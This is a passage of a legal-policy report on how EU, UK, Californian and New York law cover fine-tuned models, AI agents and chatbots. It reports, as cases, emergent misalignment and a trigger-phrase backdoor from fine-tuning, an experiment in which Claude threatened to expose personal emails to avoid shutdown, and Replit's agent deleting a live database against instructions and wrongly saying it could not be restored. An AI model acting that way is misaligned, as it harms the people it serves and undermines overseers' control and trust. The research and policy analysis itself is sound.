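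Other researchers have reproduced the effect in different settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that it also occurs after reinforcement learning. An extended version of Betley and colleagues' work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

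None of these experiments shows that ordinary fine-tuning is dangerous. The researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, and their control models, trained on secure code, stayed well behaved. But a company could train on insecure code by accident, for instance by using old software that nobody had checked. It would have no obvious reason to test its coding assistant on topics unrelated to coding, such as world government.

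During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 developed milder unexpected habits, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. It began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments and at times used little except the command line, so Cursor added rewards to correct this. Moonshot could not have found these habits by testing Kimi K2.5, because they appeared only during Cursor's training.

Compute can also overstate how much a modification changes a model's risk. A publisher might modify a base model to translate medieval land records better, using half as much compute as the model's original training. That would make the publisher a provider in the EU without making the model noticeably more dangerous.

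The EU test leaves some room for judgment. The European Commission calls the one-third ratio "indicative", and the underlying criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small modification that badly damaged a model's safety could in principle qualify. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule as covering modifiers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, so a small company that read it would reasonably conclude that it had nothing to check.

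Who holds the weights also matters. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so the modified weights stayed with OpenAI. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who made a modification, so OpenAI could be responsible. When someone modifies a downloaded model such as Kimi K2.5, the original developer doesn't control the modified weights and cannot inspect the data used to train them.

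### Two repairs that did not survive

California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that preceded SB 53, dealt with modified models directly. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. Inside Global Tech adds that the fine-tuning compute also had to be worth more than $10 million.

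A company that made a very large modification to a model became a developer itself. A model fine-tuned with less compute was a "derivative" of the original, as was an unmodified copy. According to the law firm Foley (2024), developers could not make a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original developer therefore had to consider what others might do with its model, including small modifications.

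SB 1047's fixed limit was stricter than the EU's ratio for the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Someone modifying a model of that size would reach the EU's threshold at about 1.7 × 10^26 operations but SB 1047's at 3 × 10^25, or 6% of the original training compute. A ratio lets outsiders train the most powerful models furthest without becoming responsible for them.

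SB 1047's weak point was the burden it put on developers who publish their weights. Such a developer can test how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, but cannot recall the copies or monitor thousands of strangers. The bill might have discouraged companies from publishing large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models, according to the law firm ZwillGen. SB 53 does not cover them either, and it has no category for derivatives. Composer 2 would also have fallen outside SB 1047, because its base was not a covered model.

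New York tried to address distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A student model can come close to its teacher's performance with far less compute. It usually starts with its own weights, so it is not a modified copy of the teacher, and the teacher's compute would probably not count under SB 53.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, had a second definition of "frontier model" for this situation. It covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million, a threshold that excluded students and hobbyists.

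This clause covered less than it seems to. The Act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A startup that distilled a frontier model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause mainly covered large companies that distilled their own models into cheaper versions, which is still useful because those versions may have more users than the originals. The clause also applied only to supervised learning, in which the smaller model imitates examples. A developer that used the larger model to grade the smaller one's attempts in reinforcement learning could have argued that this was not distillation.

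Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026, a week after Moonshot confirmed its part in Composer 2. Cooley notes that the amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. The definition is now nearly the same as California's, and a distilled model counts only if its developer uses more than 10^26 operations. The EU goes somewhat further for a provider's own models, because the Commission includes distillation among the steps that can be part of a single model's lifecycle.

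For distilled models, Curl proposes adding the teacher's compute to the student's. For fine-tuned models, he would count the base model's compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb and probably include Cursor, but a court would have to decide what "substantial" means for a bank or a retailer with 300 machine-learning engineers. Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology could make the change itself. But the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 indicates that the department can only recommend changes in its annual report, so the legislature would have to act.

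### The case for sparing small modifiers

The Commission had good reasons for setting its limit high. Many European companies adapt existing models instead of training their own, and a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that those making only small changes "should not be unduly burdened". A dental practice that fine-tunes a model on its appointment letters cannot evaluate whether the model could help someone design a weapon. The original developer has the staff to do this and can test in advance how its model responds to typical fine-tuning. If every modifier had to report, regulators would receive thousands of nearly identical reports and might overlook the one about a model like Composer 2.

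Some modified models also come under other rules. If a vendor fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants, the finished product is a high-risk system in the EU, however much compute the vendor used. The damage from bad fine-tuning may also be easy to repair. In the OpenAI experiments, a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model.

These are strong arguments against giving small modifiers the full duties of a provider, but they don't justify giving them none. A coding assistant is generally not a high-risk system, so there may be no one with a duty to test how fine-tuning changed it. A modifier also has to find the damage before repairing it, and the original developer never sees the modified version.

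A short test before release would take little effort. If a model gives misaligned answers to a certain set of questions 20% of the time, a sample of 20 answers has about a 99% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. Original developers could publish such questions along with their weights, so the dental practice would only have to run them and read the answers.

That would still miss some models. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and behaved almost normally otherwise, so someone who did not know the phrase would have had to look for the problem in the training data.

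## AI agents under the EU AI Act and California law

A company can also change what a model does without further training, by connecting it to a mailbox, a payment service or a database and letting it act there. The result is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps with external tools and little human involvement. The EU's one-third rule and California's compute total do not count this change, because the model's parameters stay the same. The EU AI Act regulates agents mainly according to the uses their providers intend. California's SB 53 reaches them only through the companies that train the largest models.

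### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself turns text into more text. To make an agent, a developer writes a program that runs the model in a loop. The program sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a request, such as a command to search a database. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, so the model can choose the next step. Many agents also have a memory, usually a file of notes from earlier sessions that the program adds to the text.

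*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features of agents: planning, using external tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval, changing something in the outside world, and adjusting to the results. It treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

The surrounding program carries out every action, so its permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. Suppose two companies build agents on the same model, which misreads its instructions in one of every 1,000 steps, and each agent takes 200 steps a day. Each then has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of making at least one mistake on a given day. The first agent can only read a calendar and draft replies, which an employee checks and sends, so a mistake wastes a minute of the employee's time. The second can run any command on the database that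 holds all the company's orders, so a mistake could erase them. Removing the second agent's permission to delete records would make it much safer without changing the model.

Access to information matters too. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's email. The agent found messages about a plan to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information from other emails unless the company cancelled the plan. Without access to the email, it would not have known about the shutdown or had any personal information to use as a threat.

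The same agent can perform very differently in two workplaces. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices, where it lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", did much better there. But when the same system ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The results from Anthropic's offices alone would have given a regulator a poor idea of how the system would perform at the newspaper.

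### Separate duties for the model and the agent

The AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers left the term out deliberately, choosing a functional definition of an AI system that they would not have to revise for each new design. They think an agent meets every element of that definition, which is in Article 3(1). It operates with some autonomy, and its outputs influence an environment, often more directly than a chatbot's do.

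An agent built on another company's general-purpose model therefore involves two regulated objects and at least two companies.

| What the Act regulates | Who has the duties | What triggers the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| The general-purpose model | The model's provider | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute |
| The agent | The system's provider | A high-risk intended purpose |
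| The use of the agent | The deployer | The same high-risk classification |

None of these triggers depends on the agent's permissions. A provider can give an existing agent the power to delete files or transfer money without moving it into a stricter class, as long as the intended purpose stays the same.

Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine groups by what they do and whom they affect. Recruitment agents and coding agents usually have the same technical design, but the Act treats them differently. Recruitment agents, which screen CVs and rank candidates, are high-risk. Coding agents, which write programs, run commands and deploy software, mostly have transparency duties, although EU cybersecurity law may also apply if their code goes into products.

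### What the May 2026 draft says about intended purpose

A general assistant that can do almost any office task has no obvious intended purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it was unsettled whether a provider could keep an agent out of the high-risk class simply by stating a purpose that is not high-risk, or whether authorities could consider how people actually used it.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a provider that presents a system as broadly useful must consistently rule out high-risk uses. Otherwise, the Commission will treat those uses as part of what the system is intended for. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The provider has to describe the limits clearly and concretely in all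 its materials.

Suppose a vendor's terms forbid using its assistant for recruitment, but a video on its website shows a manager asking the assistant for the five best applicants. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk. The vendor could change that by removing the video and excluding recruitment and all other high-risk uses in the manual, the contract and the sales material.

DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and expects it to set a demanding standard. Many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions, and could not avoid the high-risk classification by excluding those uses in their terms.

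A vendor could challenge the Commission's reading in court, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision, as it would for the guidelines on regression. The Act ties intended purpose to what the provider writes about its system, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. The draft repeats this distinction but treats some foreseeable uses as intended because the provider did not exclude them. The Commission's position is convincing for a vendor that advertises an assistant for "any office task", which includes screening applicants, but weaker for a vendor that lists ten harmless uses and never mentions hiring.

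The presumption also covers a lot of harmless activity. The high-risk duties apply to the whole system, so a vendor whose assistant counts as high-risk must put it through a conformity assessment even if 99% of customers use it to write emails. Most vendors will probably prefer to exclude the high-risk uses, which shifts the duties to any customer who ignores the exclusion.

### Combined agents and human approval

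The European Commission's draft also covers providers who divide a high-risk task among several programs. Suppose one agent converts CVs into a table, a second looks up which qualifications past hires had, and a third invites everyone whose row matches. The first agent might be exempt on its own, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks. But the Commission would assess all three as a single system, which is high-risk because it screens applicants. The draft explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. A New York vendor can argue that three separate scores each fall below the city's threshold, but the same argument would fail under the draft. An agent that only books interview rooms could stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output does not affect who gets the job.

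Requiring a person to approve the agent's actions does not take it out of the high-risk class either. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. In California, by contrast, a car manufacturer avoids the permit rules altogether if it requires a driver to watch the road.

A person's role can still help show that the system does very little. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system is exempt if it writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen. If the system chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. A user could easily miss this difference when changing an agent's instructions from "write this up" to "work out what we need and write it up".

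Organisations could comment on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Providers have some time, because the high-risk duties for recruitment do not begin until December 2027.

### When a customer becomes the provider

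Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if a company puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system.

The new provider may know very little about how the system works, so in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 25(2) to set out how the original provider must help. Where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

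This exception fits poorly with the draft guidelines, because together they mean that the new duty to help will seldom apply when a customer changes the purpose of a general assistant. A vendor must clearly exclude high-risk uses to keep the assistant out of the high-risk class, and the same exclusion will normally release the vendor from the duty. Without that exclusion, the assistant is already high-risk and the vendor is still its provider, so a customer who uses it for recruitment does not change its purpose. The duty will apply more often to narrow products whose makers never thought of a high-risk use.

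### A general assistant that screens job applicants

Suppose a logistics company has 600 applicants for 30 warehouse jobs in 2028. It already pays for a general assistant from a software vendor. A manager connects the assistant to the recruitment mailbox and tells it to read the CVs, rank the applicants and invite the best 60 to an interview. Annex III lists this use as high-risk. None of the exemptions for minor tasks can apply, because ranking people by their likely performance is profiling.

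Who has to test the assistant depends on how the vendor presented it.

| How the vendor presented the product | Provider of the screening system | Does the vendor owe help under Article 25(2)? |
|---|---|---|
| As suitable for any office work, with or without a bare disclaimer | The vendor | Not needed, because the vendor has the provider's duties itself |
| As a general assistant, with high-risk uses clearly excluded everywhere | The logistics company | No |
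| As a tool for summarising meetings, with no mention of hiring | The logistics company | Yes |

In the first case, the vendor should have completed a conformity assessment before selling the assistant, and the logistics company has only a deployer's duties.

In the second case, the logistics company must itself assess the system, though it did not write the software and cannot inspect the model. It might try to get information through Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. The exception for vendors that clearly exclude high-risk use is in paragraph 2 and does not mention paragraph 4. The vendor could answer that paragraph 4 is meant for companies that knowingly supply parts for a high-risk system, not for a vendor that prohibited the use.

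The rule's treatment of the two companies is defensible. The vendor told its customers not to use the assistant for hiring, so it would be unfair to make it open its files to those who do so anyway. The logistics company could have bought a recruitment product that had passed the required assessment. But the 600 applicants still face an untested screening system, and the company now responsible for it is less able to test it than the vendor.

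The company may not know that it has become a provider. A recruiter might paste 40 CVs into a chat window and ask for the best five. It is unclear whether this modifies the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider wrote, or is simply use against instructions. In the second case, nobody would have a provider's duties for the screening. Connecting the assistant permanently to the recruitment mailbox looks more like a modification. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle what counts as one.

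The change of provider can also change the regulator. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group provides both. If the vendor had trained its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise the assistant. Once the logistics company becomes the provider, a national authority is responsible and may have to find the problem among thousands of employers.

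If a company in California does the same thing, SB 53 puts no duties on the employer, and none on the vendor unless the vendor trained a frontier model. The developer of a frontier model must list the model's intended uses in a transparency report, but listing recruitment triggers no further test. The employer is still liable for discriminatory results under California's employment law, which has had specific rules on automated hiring decisions since October 2025.

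### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

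That remedy changes a permission without changing the model. Lemkin had already tried instructions, which the model could misread or ignore. If the agent has no access to the live database, the surrounding program can block the command whatever the model writes. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing permission limits outside the language model for agents generally.

Neither law required such a separation in July 2025, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models had not begun and California had not yet enacted SB 53. It is more useful to ask who would have duties if the same accident happened to a European customer in 2028, or to a Californian one today.

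| Company | EU AI Act in 2028 | SB 53 today |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, as maker of the agent | Transparency and staff-training measures, but no high-risk duties | None, unless it trains a frontier model |
| The developer of the underlying model | Documentation, plus risk assessment and incident reports if the model is in the systemic-risk tier | A transparency report and incident reports if it is a frontier model; a risk framework if the developer is also large |
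| The customer | Staff-training measures | None |

In the EU, Replit would avoid the high-risk duties because writing ordinary business software is not a listed use. The Commission's presumption about broadly marketed systems might still cover a coding agent if its maker advertised it for every kind of work. But the agent would then be high-risk because someone might use it to choose employees or assess borrowers, not because it can delete a database.

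The incident would probably not trigger a report in California either. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which are mostly events that kill or injure people or in which a catastrophic risk materialises. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Replit's agent misled a customer about a backup, rather than deceiving its developer in a way that showed such a risk.

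Safety law may not need to cover coding accidents like Lemkin's. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but Lemkin lost business data, which he later recovered. A customer can choose another product, negotiate a contract or keep better backups. If regulators investigated every coding accident, they would have less time for systems that deny people jobs or benefits.

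That argument works when the person who gave the agent its permissions also bears the loss. It works less well if the agent deletes appointments from a clinic's database, because the patients never agreed to the risk. The agent's class under the AI Act would normally be the same in both cases, and courts would have to deal with the harm afterwards. In California, under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not settle how a court should divide the blame between the clinic, the maker of the agent and the developer of the model.

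### Is the problem the definitions, the guidance or the whole approach?

One possible diagnosis is that the Act's definitions have a gap, and the best evidence for this concerns tools. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the companies behind the payment services, search engines and databases that agents use are often neither model providers nor system providers. For these companies, the Act relies mainly on contracts with the providers of high-risk systems. Suppliers of free and open-source tools do not need even a contract, unless they supply a general-purpose model. This exemption is sensible for a volunteer who publishes a calendar tool, but it means that an agent's most dangerous component may come from someone with no duties under the Act.

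Adding a definition of "agent" would not fix this and would not have helped Lemkin much. The calendar assistant and the agent with full control of the order database would both meet the definition. A law that gave them the same duties would be too strict for the calendar assistant or too lax for the database agent.

Nannini and colleagues see no gap in the definition of a system. They argue that the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle, but that providers lack official guidance on how to apply it. When they wrote in April 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specific on agents, autonomous tool use or behaviour that changes while a system is running. An official help page described the regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary". The technical standards meant to turn the Act's requirements into concrete steps were still in preparation.

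The Commission's May draft supports their diagnosis for the logistics company. The existing category covers automated screening quite well once providers know how to determine an assistant's intended purpose and that linked agents count as one system. Better guidance would change little for Replit, because coding is not among the uses listed in Annex III. The Commission can explain what the listed uses mean, but adding a use requires a formal legal act that meets the AI Act's conditions.

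Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the problem to the Act's design, which they say assumes that regulators can trace a risk to a particular model or system, assess it at a fixed time and assign it to a known company. An agent's risk can rise months after its release, when a customer connects it to a new tool, but the legal duties that apply to it do not increase. The researchers describe this as a problem of "regulatory fit" more than of scope.

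They also find that the high-risk duties suit agents poorly even when they apply. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which makes sense for a credit scorer whose predictions a bank can compare with actual defaults. But if a city uses an agent to allocate scarce housing assistance, balancing need, fairness and local priorities, there may be no single correct allocation to measure its accuracy against. Two agents could pass the same test on simple cases and treat the difficult ones very differently.

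Classification can be uncertain. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by the German AppliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the final text, so the share may be lower now. Gardhouse and colleagues also give more current examples. An agent that trains a company's staff might or might not count as part of a "vocational training institution". An agent that analyses leases might become high-risk when a court case begins, because its work would then start to resemble evaluating evidence for a judge.

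The two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest. Nannini and colleagues accept that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If the logistics company's assistant keeps notes on which candidates managers liked, those notes may have changed its rankings after six months, even though nobody has altered the model or the instructions. The provider would have to decide whether this is adaptation it planned for or a "substantial modification" that requires a new conformity assessment. Guidance could define the boundary, but the provider would still need a way to detect that the agent had crossed it.

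Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that lawmakers look beyond the model to an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings. They mention the California and New York laws as an alternative, which place heavier duties on the developer instead of the technology, but warn that this approach may miss capable agents from smaller companies. The contrast with the EU is less sharp than they suggest, because California's SB 53 considers revenue only if a developer has trained a frontier model, so it would miss Replit whatever the company's size.

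### What testing models with tools can cover

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not look at models in isolation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, evaluators have to test what such a model can do in practice, including when it is part of a larger system with tools, and not just how it answers single questions. For example, an evaluator might give the model a command line and a goal and see what it does over many steps.

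The Code names four risks that every such provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider how a model might adapt or collude with other AI systems. Independent outside evaluators have a key role in assessment. A provider that finds an unacceptable risk must restrict the model or withhold it until the provider has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

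This answers part of the criticism. If a model tends to break into other computers when given a command line, the provider should find out before thousands of companies build agents on it. Some problems, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are also easier to fix once in the model than separately in every agent.

The Code has limited force, however. Signing it is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus state that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity with the Act, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code does. The testing duties also apply only to models in the systemic-risk tier, so an agent built on a smaller model may not have undergone this testing.

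The tests also focus on large-scale harm. A model can pass every evaluation for cyberattacks and still delete a customer's records by mistake. Evaluators cannot test every combination of tools and permissions that customers will later choose. The model's provider must tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, so Replit could learn that a model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. But unless the agent is high-risk, the AI Act does not require the agent's maker to respond by removing its permission to delete records.

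## Chatbots under platform, search and companion laws

Britain and the EU wrote their online safety laws for social networks and search engines, so a chatbot has duties under them only if it counts as one or the other. California and China have since made rules for companion chatbots, but it is less clear whether those rules cover the general assistants that many people also turn to for company.

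### What the UK's Online Safety Act covers

The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. According to the parliamentary briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), they must also protect children from some legal content, such as material promoting eating disorders. The Act applies to three kinds of service. A user-to-user service lets people encounter content that other users posted or generated there. A search service searches more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornography and must check its users' ages.

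Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. It explained how the Act applies to chatbots after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with one, and after users of a chatbot platform made imitations of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died. According to Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), a chatbot is part of a user-to-user service if people can share its output with each other, talk to it as a group, or publish characters for others to use. It is a search service if it gives live results from several websites. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) adds that the Act imposes no duties for a chatbot that talks only to one user at a time, does not search and cannot generate pornography.

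Suppose a 15-year-old in Leeds talks to a chatbot every evening about hurting herself. If she found the chatbot's character in a library that other users contribute to, the UK's Online Safety Act requires the company to assess and reduce the risk to her. If she uses an app that answers from its model alone, the company has no duties under the Act, even if the replies are identical.

The Act covers only some of a general assistant's replies. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that ChatGPT, Claude and other mainstream chatbots can search the web, which makes them search services. But the Act's safety duties for search services apply only to what a user encounters in or through search results. The Act therefore covers the reply if the girl asks for a helpline number and the assistant looks it up, but not if she describes her day and the assistant answers without searching.

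### Grok on X and Grok on its own

In January 2026 regulators learned that people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people, including children. They did this through Grok's account on the social network X, though Grok is also available as a separate service. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X is a user-to-user service, so any image its users shared there counted as user-generated content, whether a person or a program had made it.

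Ofcom could not do the same for standalone Grok, writing that February that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by the service (Ofcom, 2026). Images that a chatbot makes without searching are in scope only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom could therefore only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. These checks keep children from seeing such images but do not protect the people shown in them.

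The Act's drafters assumed that users bring harmful content to a service and that the harm begins when other users see it. That assumption fits a social network, but an image generator makes the content itself, and the user can save the picture and email it to a victim's classmates. The company best able to stop the image from being made had no duty to do so, while X had to deal with it once somebody posted it.

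Ofcom's investigation into X was still open in October 2026, when Ofcom narrowed it to the duties on illegal content. During the investigation, Ofcom had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes access pornography on X, and the company fixed this, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

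### A power that ministers have not yet used

The British government proposed an amendment within two months. On 2 March, the ministers Hanson and Levitt explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April. It lets a minister extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services" by regulation, but does not itself place any duty on chatbots. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes AI services as internet services that can produce AI-generated content, in whole or in part.

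This category no longer depends on searching or sharing, so it includes standalone Grok and the app in Leeds. It would also include a supermarket website with a recipe-writing program, unless the regulations exclude it. Critics quoted in Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* objected to letting ministers make such choices without full parliamentary approval.

The UK government opened a consultation on 8 December 2026 about which services to cover and what to require of them. It closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are to follow later that year (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Ofcom still has no new powers over one-to-one chatbots, almost a year after the Grok images appeared.

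The regulations will give the girl in Leeds less protection than she would have on a social network, because the new power concerns only illegal content and criminal offences. The regulations could cover encouraging suicide, which is a crime, but advice on living on 500 calories a day may be legal, and only the Act's separate duties to children deal with such material. A second law passed in April allows ministers to restrict children's access to online services or particular features, and the government has consulted on minimum ages for chatbots. The gap affects many families, since eight in ten British children now use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and some in each group use them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

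The Crime and Policing Act also made it an offence, whatever the type of service, to make or supply tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. These offences fit a "nudification" app well. They are harder to apply to a general chatbot that people misuse in this way, because the offence on child sexual abuse images concerns things "made or adapted" for that use.

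### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU has applied its existing search-engine category to a chatbot. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI reported 120.4 million users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025 and about 159 million for the six months to March 2026.

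On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", the first chatbot to receive that designation. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web in response to prompts. The additional duties that come with the designation begin in January 2027.

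The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". That wording can cover a paragraph summarising five web pages, so the Commission's reading is fairly natural when ChatGPT searches the web. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, also point to a recital of the AI Act that anticipates chatbots being used as search engines.

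They also argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it does not search. They reason that training compresses much of the internet into the model's parameters, so an answer from those parameters meets the same need as a list of links. This argument is much less convincing. The model visits no website when it answers this way, and a printed encyclopedia also meets people's need for information without being a search engine. The DSA's rule for counting users also fits poorly, because it refers to people who see information that the service has "indexed".

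The number of search users depends on how the product works. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% of queries. If OpenAI made ChatGPT search less often, the reported number of search users could fall even if just as many people used ChatGPT. With 159 million users, OpenAI is well above the threshold, but a competitor with 50 million might not be.

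Lorente and Gardhouse would also treat ChatGPT partly as a platform, because users can build customised versions (custom GPTs) and offer them to others. The Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine. A Commission source told Agence Europe, in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is. So two similar assistants can fall into different legal categories because one company also owns a social network.

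Being classified as a search engine can also have advantages. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision on Google lets chatbots with search functions qualify for some of Google's search data if they meet the Digital Markets Act's definition of a search engine. That act is the EU's competition law for large platforms. A chatbot company could have good reason to call its product a search engine under that law and resist that label under the Digital Services Act.

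### Which risks the search-engine label covers

OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the spread of illegal content through its service and the risks the service poses to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

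These duties suit some problems well. If ChatGPT searches the news before an election and repeatedly gives the wrong polling date, the error comes from the search function and affects one of the listed interests. The same is true if its summaries draw readers away from newspapers, since OpenAI must also consider risks to media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI will have to publish a register of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT.

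It is unclear whether the duties cover ordinary conversation. Suppose the girl lived in Lyon instead of Leeds and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm for three months, and ChatGPT never ran a search. Her mental well-being is plainly one of the listed interests, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission designated a search engine, which she never used. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages.

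The DSA's wording provides a good answer to that argument. It requires companies to assess risks from the design of a service "and its related systems", and ChatGPT uses the same model, memory and interface for search and conversation. The Commission's announcement also refers to its power to examine related systems "where applicable". But Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the question open. If OpenAI's narrow reading prevailed, the company would have to study how ChatGPT chooses web pages about self-harm but not how it responds to a user who regularly confides in it.

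Smaller companion apps fall outside the strictest tier. An app with 4 million European users, most of them lonely teenagers, would be well below the threshold, and if it doesn't search the web, it isn't a search engine either. The threshold makes sense for elections, where a service needs a large audience to do much damage. But emotional dependence can be just as severe for each user of a small app, and companion apps may well attract more of the people at risk.

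### California's definition of a companion chatbot

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, defines a "companion chatbot" by how it interacts with users. The term covers AI systems with a natural language interface that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition also mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions. Search functions, sharing features and the number of users do not affect whether a chatbot qualifies.

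The law has three exclusions:

- bots used only for customer service, a company's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- video game characters that can discuss only the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship or give answers likely to provoke an emotional response

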